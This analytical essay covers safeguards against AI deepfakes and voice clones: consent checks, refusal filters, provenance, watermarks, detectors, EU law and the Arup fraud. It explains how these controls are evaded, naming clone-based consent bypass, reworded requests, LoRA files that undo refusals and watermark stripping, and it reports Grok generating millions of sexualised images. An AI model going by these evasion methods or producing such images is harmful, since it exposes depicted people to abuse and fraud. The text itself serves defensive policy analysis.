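A licence for the teacher's voice protects her only if the person copying it has to show the licence. That person often uses a company's website or app, and the company can require the licence. It can apply output controls, which are measures that check, refuse or limit what a generation service produces. Apart from the user, the company is usually the only party present when the copy is made, before it has deceived or humiliated anyone.

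Services use four main controls, and all of them miss some copies and obstruct some people who have done nothing wrong.

| Control | What the service checks | What it misses | Whom it wrongly obstructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of agreement | Whether the person giving consent matches the reference sample | Statements that the copier has faked | Owners who sound different that day or can no longer speak |
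| List of protected people | Whether a request names or resembles someone on the list | Copies of everybody else | Namesakes, lookalikes and satirists |
| Refused categories | Whether the request or the result is of a forbidden type, such as a sexual image of a real person | Reworded requests and misjudged images | Doctors, artists and people selling swimwear |
| Account identification and logs | Who the user is | Users with false or stolen details | People with good reasons to stay anonymous |

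### Matching the speaker to the sample

A speaker usually reads a consent statement aloud to prove agreement. A recognition network computes one identity embedding from the statement and another from the reference sample, and the service makes the clone only if their similarity score is above a threshold. If someone uploads another person's clip and then reads the statement in their own voice, the score should fall below the threshold.

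The service has to choose the threshold, and no choice avoids both errors. Suppose it receives 10,000 requests a week, of which 9,900 come from people cloning their own voices and 100 from strangers reading the statement themselves. With invented but plausible error rates, the results might look like this:

| Threshold | True speakers rejected | Strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1%, or 99 a week | 8%, or 8 a week |
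| 0.5 | 4%, or 396 a week | 2%, or 2 a week |
| 0.6 | 15%, or 1,485 a week | 0.2%, or one every five weeks |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 stops about two more strangers a week and turns away 1,089 more customers, some of whom will go to a competitor that doesn't check. A company therefore has a commercial reason to keep the threshold low. The customers it rejects will also include people whose illness has already changed their speech, and someone who has completely lost her voice cannot read the statement. A service needs another way to establish these people's consent, such as having staff review each case.

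The table assumes that the stranger uses his own voice. If he plays a clone of the teacher reading the statement, raising the threshold hardly helps. ZipVoice's clones scored almost as high as real recordings of the same speaker, so a threshold high enough to reject most such clones would also reject many real speakers. A service can ask for a sentence it has just made up, which defeats an old recording but not a voice-cloning program, which can speak any sentence. It could also test whether the statement is synthetic, though that test makes errors too.

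Someone who already has a clone good enough to pass the check has less need of the service, though they might still want a better or more reliable copy. The check is therefore most useful against people who have no other tool or won't bother to find one.

### Lists, refusals and logs

A service can block requests that name anyone on a list of protected people. This is simple, but users can easily evade it by describing the person instead. Checking faces or voices is more thorough, but the service must then store an identity embedding for everyone it protects. Long lists also cause false matches. If a recognition system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000 and the list has 10,000 people on it, about 63 per cent of ordinary users would match somebody (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, if the errors are independent). A stricter threshold would reduce that figure but miss more copies of the people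 listed. Services therefore have a reason to keep their lists short, and a short list will contain film stars and politicians rather than private individuals such as teachers.

Refusing to generate a whole category of content protects even people the service has never heard of. The service can check the written request, the finished picture or both. Refusal by category suits sexual imagery, because the picture itself shows what is wrong with it. It suits voice fraud much less, because a fraudulent request can be identical to a legitimate one. A fraudster could request "Please pay for the school trip by Friday" in a teacher's voice, but a school might well want to generate the same sentence with her permission.

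Identifying account holders does not directly prevent misuse, but it may deter a user who knows that the company has his card details and a record of every clip he uploaded. It would also give the company useful information to hand over under a subpoena of the sort the NO FAKES bill allows. However, it creates a large store of sensitive records, mostly about people who did nothing wrong.

### Six voice services in 2025

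In March 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports released *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, the clearest test of these controls in voice products. It covered Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify, and found that four of the six did not take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), Consumer Reports investigators tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked them to tick a box confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice, or to make a similar declaration. Descript made them read and record a consent statement, but Consumer Reports thought this was easy to get round. Resemble AI's safeguards were also somewhat stronger than a tick box, but still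 fallible.

Companies that were stricter about consent were not always stricter about identity. Claburn, a reporter for The Register, notes that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account. Descript asked for a spoken statement from users it could not identify, while the other three had no real consent check and knew little about who their customers were.

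A tick box may deter a hesitant user, and a careless user who ticks it falsely has lied to the company. But it is unlikely to deter a fraudster who plans to use the teacher's voice to lie to her pupils' parents. Consumer Reports asked the companies to add a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent, and argued that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law.

The test showed that in early 2025 an unskilled person could make an unauthorised clone with a well-known commercial product, without needing an open-weight model. It did not measure how often people did this, and the companies may have tightened their rules since.

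### Sora and the opt-in face

OpenAI tried a more ambitious form of consent in Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos that it released in autumn 2025. Users could scan their own faces and let the app generate videos of them. iAfrica reports that OpenAI renamed the feature from "cameos" to "characters" after losing a court case to a company called Cameo.

OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes characters that included a person's voice as well as appearance. A character's owner chose who could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. The owner could also see and delete any video containing the character, including other people's unpublished drafts. Stricter settings limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to the person's looks.

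On paper, Sora's controls offered an unusually complete form of consent to the copy. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent, but they can seldom see what others are making with their data, whereas Sora showed them. However, people could not use these controls to recall a video that someone had already saved and posted elsewhere.

The problems arose with people who had not enrolled. OpenAI's policy required living people to opt in, yet users made videos of the American actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. Sora's model may have learned his appearance in training, as ChatGPT probably had with the celebrities in the study by Kramer and colleagues, in which case users did not need a scan of his face. On 20 October 2025 Cranston, OpenAI, SAG-AFTRA and three organisations representing agents issued a joint statement about protecting voices and likenesses, according to iphonewalle's *OpenAI Strengthens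 Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

The opt-in rule covered only living people. The families of Robin Williams, George Carlin and Martin Luther King Jr. complained. OpenAI paused videos of King after his daughter Bernice objected, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (2025). In effect, the company blocked one more person after videos of him had already circulated. Most families don't have a relative as famous as King or his daughter's access to journalists.

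By March 2026 OpenAI also let users make videos from photographs of family and friends. The user had to declare that everyone in the picture had agreed, the same kind of declaration that Consumer Reports had found weak in voice products. OpenAI partly made up for this by applying stricter content rules to these videos than to characters, and stricter rules still when the photograph showed a child. Someone with the teacher's staff photograph could therefore have made a video of her by falsely declaring that she had agreed, but would have found it harder to make an obscene video.

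The day after publishing that account of its safeguards, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The app had peaked at about 3.3 million downloads in November and shut down on 26 April 2026. It had alarmed Hollywood (AP, 2026), but nothing indicates that consent was the reason for the closure. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), the company wanted to simplify its product range, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a report that it preferred more profitable investments. The closure leaves the design largely untested, because seven months is too short to learn whether people would have used the controls or noticed misuse in time. It also shows that a private consent system lasts only as long as the company wants to run it.

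### Eleven days of Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was slow to refuse requests for sexualized images of people. On 29 December 2025 Musk's social network, X, offered its users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that users flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly.

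The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated on X over 11 days. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about 3 million sexualised images in total. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at 190 a minute and the number showing children at 23,000. Conger and colleagues' analysis for the New York Times put the number of sexualised images of women at at least 1.8 million over nine days, close to the Center's figure of almost two million.

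The sample is large enough that random error shifts the main estimate by only about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, so the true number could be between about 18,500 and 27,500 by chance. Classification is a bigger source of doubt. The Center used AI to help sort the images, "sexualised" covers much more than nudity, and the total may include images of invented people and of users who edited their own pictures. But even if only a tenth of the images were non-consensual pictures of real people, that would be 300,000 in under two weeks.

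Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January. Charging for the feature reduced the number of people who could use it and gave X the payment details of those who did, but paying users could still use it for abuse. Restrictions also protect people only in the products that have them, and Engadget adds that the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people after X had applied its restrictions.

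### When refusing becomes a legal duty

Until 2 December 2026, a company in the EU could treat such refusals largely as a matter of its own policy, subject to general laws on data and illegal content. On that date, two new prohibitions in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, began to apply. National governments and the European Parliament both added them in March 2026, two months after the Grok affair, to a package of amendments that the European Commission had proposed without them in November 2025 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*).

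The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their "explicit consent for that generation or manipulation". Under this wording, the person must consent to the copy, not just to the original photograph. The other covers child sexual abuse material and has no exception for consent.

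A provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market, breaks the rules in either of two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make such material. This covers "nudifier" apps, which turn an ordinary portrait into a fake nude.
- The system was made for something else, but forbidden material is a foreseeable and repeatable result that needs no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

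The second rule makes an output control a legal duty. A general image editor is lawful, but a capable one can nearly always produce nudes of a real person unless safeguards prevent it, so its provider needs working safeguards to sell it in the EU. The regulation's preamble lists suitable measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abusive accounts. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

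A system meant for intimate images can stay on the market if it has a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A box ticked by the user is unlikely to be enough. Most general services will probably refuse all nudity, even when the depicted person consents, because that is easier than verifying consent. People who want intimate images of themselves will then have to use a specialised service.

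Under the definition of "realistic", a depiction must show a face, voice or body credibly but need not match the person's actual appearance, a point that earlier laws often left open. A nude of the pupil is therefore forbidden even if the model invented the body.

The definition of intimate parts is narrower. The preamble excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no explicit activity. Many of Grok's users had asked for pictures of women in bikinis, so an unknown but possibly large share of the January images would fall outside the prohibition on non-consensual intimate material. The women in those images would have to rely on other laws, however degrading they found the pictures.

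### What the ban leaves unclear

The hardest question is how well a safeguard must work. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble also accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood and match the state of the art. Neither sets a numerical threshold. A filter that stops 99.9 per cent of a million attempts still lets through 1,000 images, and each may show a different person. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) cites the blocks used by OpenAI and Google as existing safeguards and adds that users can get round them. If the best-funded companies set the state of the art and their filters still fail, a regulator has to decide whether matching those filters is enough.

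It is also uncertain what counts as a significant technical modification. Retraining a model for a week surely does. Loading a small LoRA file that someone else made takes a few clicks and can undo a model's refusals. If that does not count, the original model's developer may have to guard against it.

The rules on use also have a gap, because they apply to a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude personal, non-professional activity. A classmate who makes a nude image of the pupil for his friends therefore seems to fall outside this part of the act, although criminal law may well apply to him. The ban protects the pupil mainly by making it harder for the classmate to find a tool.

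National authorities handle enforcement for most systems, while the EU's AI Office handles it for some, including those built into the largest platforms, such as Grok on X. Köver reports that Germany's authority, the Bundesnetzagentur, received more than 40 new staff positions for its duties under the act. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* says that people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The Commission has also published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so some of these doubts may soon be resolved.

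The ban changes little for the teacher, the voice actor and the essayist. It covers a clone of the teacher's voice in a sexual recording, but not one used to ask parents for money. No equivalent rule requires a voice service to check consent for ordinary speech. Article 50 of the act separately requires labelling, whether or not the person copied agreed.

### The models that nobody supervises

The main objection to all these controls is that they inconvenience honest customers, while a determined copier can avoid them by running an open-weight model on their own computer. There, no company asks for a consent statement, compares faces or keeps a log, and the user can remove any filter that comes with the model. Downloaded copies keep working even if the developer later regrets the release.

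The objection is correct about what is possible. Only changes made before a model's release, such as leaving sexual images out of the training data, have much chance of lasting, and even then someone can fine-tune the model on such images later.

European law divides responsibility between the developer of an open model and anyone who modifies it. Köver explains that someone who deliberately modifies such a model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes liable for the result as a new system. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned that making developers answer for every conceivable misuse would cripple open research and leave the market to the few dominant companies. The regulation's preamble accordingly says that the corrections a provider must make should be reasonable given how it released the system, and mentions open-source releases. This is fair to developers, but a person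 who modifies a model in private faces little risk of being held liable until somebody finds out.

How much this matters depends on which tools offenders use. For sexual images, the available evidence suggests that they mostly use hosted services that require no skill. Grok's users only had to type a request on a social network. Köver describes nudifier sites that ask for an email address, offer the first few pictures free and are simple enough for children to use. The Commission says that app stores are often the main route to such apps, and on the day the ban began to apply, it asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about this.

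For the audit *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in such material or associated with it. Eight women appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. The searches also found "gateway" pages for 22 members, which put a politician's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudifier app. The people who run these pages evidently expect visitors to click on a service rather than install a model.

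This evidence is biased toward public services, because a search of public websites cannot find a picture that someone made at home and showed to a few friends. Nobody can therefore use it to calculate what share of fakes comes from private use of open models. Many nudifier services may also run on open-weight models. If they do, the open release still contributed to the harm, but their users depend on someone to keep the website online, take payments and pay for computing power.

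Controls inside generation services can reduce abuse even when open models are available. For years before Grok's image feature appeared, anyone with suitable hardware and some patience could use an open model to make a fake nude from a stranger's photograph. But within days of the feature being added to a popular social network, users had made millions of sexualised images. Many of them would probably not have installed a model to do it. A small amount of effort may be enough to stop people who act on a whim or a dare, as some of a pupil's classmates might.

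Friction is less effective against suppliers, because one skilled person can build a site that removes the effort for thousands of others. Controlling suppliers means making their sites hard to host, advertise and pay for. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's ban to cover gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models, and want app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars to have duties of their own. They also show that this will be difficult, because the sites are small and often based outside the EU, and early evidence suggests that bans may drive some of the trade underground. Even after the authorities seized one large site, CFAKE, in June 2026, Google searches for ten members' names still returned its pages at the end of September.

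The objection is stronger for voice fraud. Consumer Reports showed that fraudsters could use ordinary commercial products, but not that they depended on them. A classmate who makes a fake nude usually acts alone, whereas a gang that telephones hundreds of parents needs only one member who can install a model, and the proceeds of the fraud will cover his time. Even if every commercial service could perfectly verify that a voice sample came from the person submitting it, the gang might lose only an afternoon setting up its own model. The check would stop amateurs, such as a pupil with a grudge or a school employee in a dispute with the principal.

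## Provenance, detection and checks by the recipient

A gang that runs its own model needs no generation service, so the next people who could stop the fraud are those who receive the copy. They might ask whether AI made the recording of the teacher, where it came from, and whether she agreed to it. They can learn at most the first two from provenance, a record of a file's origin and how it was made.

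Suppose the school has a licence for the teacher's voice and uses a commercial service to produce her welcome message in six languages. An angry parent uses the same service to fake a recording of her insulting a pupil. The service marks everything it generates, so both files carry the same mark. Anyone who checks will learn that both are synthetic, but not which one she allowed. The service could add a signed statement that the speaker consented, but the signature would prove only who made the statement. If the service had only asked the user to tick a box confirming consent, the statement would be no better evidence than the ticked box.

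### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph. The main standard for signing it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which grew out of projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. The coalition calls its signed records Content Credentials. As the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describes it, a camera, editing program or image generator builds a record from a few parts:

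1. The program writes assertions about the file, for example that an AI model produced it on a certain date.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the picture or sound, which ties the assertions to that exact content.
3. It combines these in a claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into one unit, called a manifest, and attaches it to the file.

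To check the file, another program recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. The two hashes differ if someone has changed the picture without signing it again. The program then tests the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate naming the signer. C2PA (2025) chose an existing type of certificate to make the standard easy for other systems to adopt. An editing program that supports the standard adds a new manifest when the user exports the picture, so the file can carry a record of its history.

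This works well against secret alteration, but it doesn't make the assertions true. The specification bases trust on the identity of the signer. Someone could point a signing camera at a screen showing a fake of the teacher and get a valid record of a photograph taken that afternoon.

The record is also easy to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip it out, and concludes that the record is evidence only when it is present. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a forger can also delete it before posting. A file without a record may therefore be a fake whose maker removed it, a real photograph sent through a messaging app, or a picture from one of the many cameras that don't sign their files.

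One exception is a newspaper that signs every photograph it publishes. If its readers know this, an unsigned picture under its name should make them suspicious. The essayist has a simpler protection, because readers can check whether a new essay appears on her own site. The Maryland principal had no similar protection, because people don't sign what they haven't said, and so he had no record to produce.

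### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, so it can survive when the metadata disappears. The mathematics is easiest to follow in text, which a language model produces in tokens (words or parts of words). In one common method, before each token is chosen, the program uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, then slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can reconstruct the two halves and count the green tokens.

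In unmarked text, about half of the tokens should be green. If g of T tokens are green, the score is

z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2)

which measures how far the count is from what chance would produce. With 130 green tokens out of 200, z is (130 − 100)/7.07, or about 4.2, and unmarked text would reach that less than once in 50,000 attempts. With 13 out of 20, the proportion is the same, but unmarked text would do as well about one time in eight. A watermark could therefore identify a fake essay but not a message asking an editor to use new bank details.

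For pictures, developers often train two networks together. One adds a faint pattern that stands for a number, and the other learns to read the number back after the developers have compressed, cropped or otherwise damaged the picture. The first network thus learns to spread the pattern in ways that survive the damage. Sound can carry a watermark in a similar way. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, compares the durability of several watermarks:

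| Watermark | Where it goes | Reported durability |
|---|---|---|
| Green and red lists | Text | Fragile when someone paraphrases |
| SynthID, from Google | Text | Moderate, and needs a long text |
| Stable Signature | Pictures | Over 90% after cropping away 90% of the picture |
| SynthID-Image, from Google | Pictures | Over 99% after common edits |
| StegaStamp | Pictures | Survives printing and photographing the print |

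These figures mostly show what happens when people share a picture ordinarily, and are less informative about deliberate attacks. According to the survey, no watermark is secure against a determined attacker with full access to how it works.

Watermarks help only if the tool used to make the copy adds one. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that provenance fails when people run open-source tools on their own computers. Chatterbox, an open-weight voice model, adds an inaudible watermark by default, but anyone who can read the code can delete the line that adds it.

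When a file carries both metadata and a watermark, the two can contradict each other. If someone opens an AI picture in an ordinary editing program and exports it, the new metadata may describe an edited photograph while the watermark still identifies an AI model. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* mentions this concern, and a viewer would have no obvious way to resolve the contradiction.

### What reaches the viewer

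Most people will never run a checking program, so in practice provenance marks help only if a platform reads them and shows a label. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested this in September 2026 for *Drowning in AI Slop*. They used ten popular tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, and found machine-readable marks in 15 of them. They then posted the files on four platforms and looked for an automatic label a day later. The last column gives results from an earlier test they cite, which used files from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

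| Platform | Files labelled, September 2026 | Earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 14% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | About a third |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | Not included |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | About half |

Overall, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61 per cent). Instagram in particular seems to have improved a lot, although the two tests used different files. Some of the failures had little to do with technical difficulty. TikTok and YouTube missed OpenAI's files, which carried Content Credentials, and X missed a picture from Meta's own generator. Some labels on Instagram and YouTube appear only in the post's description, one or two taps away.

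When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the posted files again, most of the original marks were gone. Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognise their own marks, which supports the claim that watermarks outlast metadata, although the number of files was small. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file. If someone saves a labelled fake from another platform and posts it elsewhere, the copy may therefore have no label and few of its original marks.

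The results were worse for posts already in circulation. The researchers collected 10,722 posts, mostly by searching for subjects such as war and floods, and examined 500 of them by hand. Of those they judged to be deepfakes in these sensitive contexts, only 33 per cent had a platform label, and the median number of views was 160,000. The true share labelled may be even lower, because the researchers counted a post as fake only if it showed clear visible signs, and the most convincing fakes show none. They also counted realistic scenes with invented people as deepfakes, so the figure is not specific to copies of real people. They did not assess labels for synthetic sound, so the results do not show how often platforms would label a clone of the teacher's voice.

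Labelling only some AI content can itself do harm. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labels made people less likely to believe true claims that came with AI pictures and more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label. Viewers who often see labels may start to treat a missing label as a sign that a picture is real.

A voice actor could lose a client if a platform wrongly labels their real recording as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined platforms' policies and found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when their work is mislabeled this way.

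### Detectors that need no mark

A detector looks for traces that generation leaves behind, such as odd skin textures or unnatural high-frequency detail in speech. It needs no cooperation from the forger, which makes it attractive for copies made with open-weight models. But because it is trained on earlier fakes, it can miss those from new generators, which leave different traces.

In 2025 Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of real and fake files that people had come across online the year before, with 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 pictures. On the usual measure of how well detectors separate real from fake, open-source ones scored 50 per cent lower for video, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for pictures than in older laboratory tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.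 Text detectors have the same weakness, and the one that Chakrabarty and colleagues tried missed nearly all the literary imitations from fine-tuned models.

Even a good detector gives many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a phone company screens 100,000 calls, of which 100 use a cloned voice. A detector that catches 90 per cent of clones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real voices would raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 50 would be right, and customers would soon ignore them. The same detector would be much more useful to an investigator who already has reason to doubt a recording.

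### The EU's marking rule

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative systems to ensure that their synthetic audio, pictures, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account.

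The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The text adopted by the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to adapt. This extension entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duty took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Providers that don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

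Since August, a separate rule in Article 50(4) has required the people and organisations that use these systems to disclose visibly that a deepfake is artificial. But Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the rule exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, and they think this exemption could cover a large share of social media users.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out what a provider can do to comply. Independent experts drafted it, signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. The code states that no single technique is good enough, so it generally requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for files that people can share online. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, with an exception for very short texts.

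The marks, taken together, should survive compression, cropping, screenshots, changes of pitch, and playing a recording aloud and recording it again. Signatories must also test them against deliberate attacks. They must provide a tool for checking the marks, normally free of charge, and delete uploads immediately after each check. At present, a parent who suspects a fake might have to try one company's tool after another, but signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark checks work together in some way. Detectors that need no mark remain optional because they were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the law's standard.

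The code leaves two of the gaps described above largely open. It only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. Developers of open-source systems must provide marks, but they need only advise users against removing the metadata. The code also keeps personal details out of the standard record unless they are strictly necessary or the user asks for them. This protects honest users' privacy, but it means the record will normally identify a company rather than the person who made the copy.

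By the end of July about 190 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission. Its list for providers includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the voice company Resemble AI. It does not include ElevenLabs or xAI, the maker of Grok, but both must still obey Article 50(2) if they offer their systems in the EU.

Invisible watermarks have become more common. *AI Watermarking* (2026) identified only Google, Meta and Amazon as having deployed them by September 2025. A year later, Rijsbosch and colleagues also found Google's SynthID in files from OpenAI and Runway. But they found both of the code's layers in the output of only three of the ten tools. Some of the others may use watermarks that no public tool can read, and most providers still had ten weeks before the 2 December deadline. Nobody has yet had time to measure what changed on that date.

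### A video call in Hong Kong

These measures all assume that someone has a file and a reason to examine it. A parent who answers the phone has neither, and must decide what to do during the call. A phone call carries no signed metadata. A watermark might survive transmission, but something would have to check for it, and the gang's own model would not have added one.

In the best-known corporate case, in January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected fraud but stopped doubting after a video conference in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues appeared to take part. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake.

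The police believed the fraudsters had made the footage in advance from public videos. The figures on the screen asked the employee for a self-introduction, gave instructions and ended the meeting abruptly, with no real conversation. The fraudsters kept in touch afterwards by message, email and further calls. The employee transferred HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts in 15 payments. The fraud lasted about a week and came to light when the employee contacted head office. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim and said nobody had broken into its computer systems.

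In *The enforced technical mandate*, Romero-Moreno treats the case as evidence that companies need stronger technical protection. The outcome also depended heavily on procedure. The employee was right to be suspicious at first, but dropped the suspicion after accepting the familiar faces in the video as proof. Asking a question might have exposed prerecorded footage, but it would be a poor defence against a system that can reply in a copied voice. Calling the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory would have exposed the fraud however good the fake was.

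Romero-Moreno also describes how fraudsters in Hong Kong stole $18.5 million in cryptocurrency in 2025 without video, by using a clone of a finance manager's voice to authorise a transfer.

### Why a voice or face no longer proves identity

Unlike a password, a voice isn't secret, and its owner can't change it once someone has copied it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recognised in its 2017 digital identity guidelines that biometric characteristics are not secrets, and allowed them only in combination with a physical device. Cloning has made this warning much more urgent, because someone can now use a public clip of a person's voice to generate any sentence a bank asks for.

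Some banks have let customers identify themselves by saying a set phrase on the phone. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account using his date of birth and a clone of his voice made with ElevenLabs. His test showed that such an attack was possible, but not how common it was. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint to authorize large transfers.

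Face checks on phones have a similar weakness. A fraudster can hold a picture or mask in front of the camera, or bypass the camera and feed generated video straight into the app, which Romero-Moreno calls an injection attack. Asking the user to blink or turn their head helps against a printed photograph but much less against a generated face that can do both. Services therefore also try to confirm that the video comes from the phone's camera. Romero-Moreno cites a 2,665 per cent rise in injection attacks, but the figure comes from iProov, which sells protection against them. A rise that steep may also mean there were few attacks to begin with.

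A bank that gives up voice recognition can use a key held on the customer's phone instead:

1. When the customer registers, the phone creates a private key, which stays on the phone, and a public key, which it sends to the bank.
2. When someone calls and asks for access, the bank sends a new random number to the registered phone.
3. The customer unlocks the phone, and it signs the number with the private key.
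4. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

A recording of the customer doesn't help a fraudster with this. She may still use her face to unlock the phone, but a fraudster would need the phone as well as a copy of her face. The main weak point is the process for replacing a lost phone. If a call centre registers a new one for anybody who sounds like her, a fraudster again needs only a copy of her voice.

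Families and small organisations can check who is calling without provenance or detection technology. In December 2024 the FBI advised people to agree on a secret word with their relatives. It also advised them to hang up on suspicious callers and ring back on a number they had looked up themselves. A caller can fake the number shown on the screen, so it doesn't prove who is calling. The person receiving the call should ask for the secret word and never offer it, because a fraudster who hears it could use it on another relative.

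For the parents in the teacher's case, ringing the school back is better than using a secret word. Every family can find the school's number, but a word shared with several hundred families is unlikely to stay secret. The school could also announce that its staff never ask for money by phone or voice message. Both measures would work even against a perfect clone, because nobody has to judge how the teacher sounds.

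A company can go further and refuse to treat any call as an instruction to pay. If a large transfer needs a second employee's approval, and that employee has to confirm it separately with whoever requested it, fraudsters must deceive two people through two channels. This also slows down real payments. The rule gives little protection if the chief executive can waive it when in a hurry, because a fraudster posing as the chief executive will claim to be in a hurry.

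Checking the payer's identity does not help when the payer has been deceived. If the parents send the money themselves, their bank sees the right customers using the right phone and key. Whether they get any of it back depends on liability rules.

### How much fraud involves cloning

Impersonation fraud is common, but official figures don't measure how much of it uses cloned voices or faces. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, including $2.95 billion to impersonators. The FBI's internet crime centre counted $16.6 billion in reported losses for the same year, including $2.77 billion from business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. Some losses may appear in both agencies' totals, so adding the totals together could count them twice.

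These categories describe the false story a fraudster told, so they don't show whether a voice was cloned. A fraudster who pretends to be from the tax office doesn't need to copy anyone in particular, and much impersonation happens by text or email. Victims often can't tell whether a voice was cloned, performed by an actor or distorted by a bad line, and many never report the loss. The 2024 totals therefore can't support an estimate of the share due to cloning, and the whole $2.95 billion would be far too high an estimate.

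Commercial figures do not fill the gap. Romero-Moreno cites an average loss of over $500,000 per deepfake fraud, taken from a security company's blog. Companies investigate and publicise large losses more often than small ones, and one case like Arup's would raise the average of 50 incidents by about half a million dollars. Such figures probably omit a parent who loses £300 to a fake teacher. Romero-Moreno also cites a forecast that fraud will cost $58.3 billion by 2030, but this covers fraud in general.

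Ringing back works equally well against a voice clone, a human mimic and a forged email, so a school or company can justify it without knowing how common each one is. Knowing how common cloning is matters more for measures aimed only at cloning, such as phone companies screening every call.

### When everyone knows it is fake

Labels, detectors and return calls help only when the harm depends on someone believing something false. A sexual picture of the pupil harms him even under a large "AI-generated" label, and the label might make some of his classmates feel freer to pass it on as a joke. A watermark could help investigators find the service that produced the picture, but by then his humiliation would already have begun.

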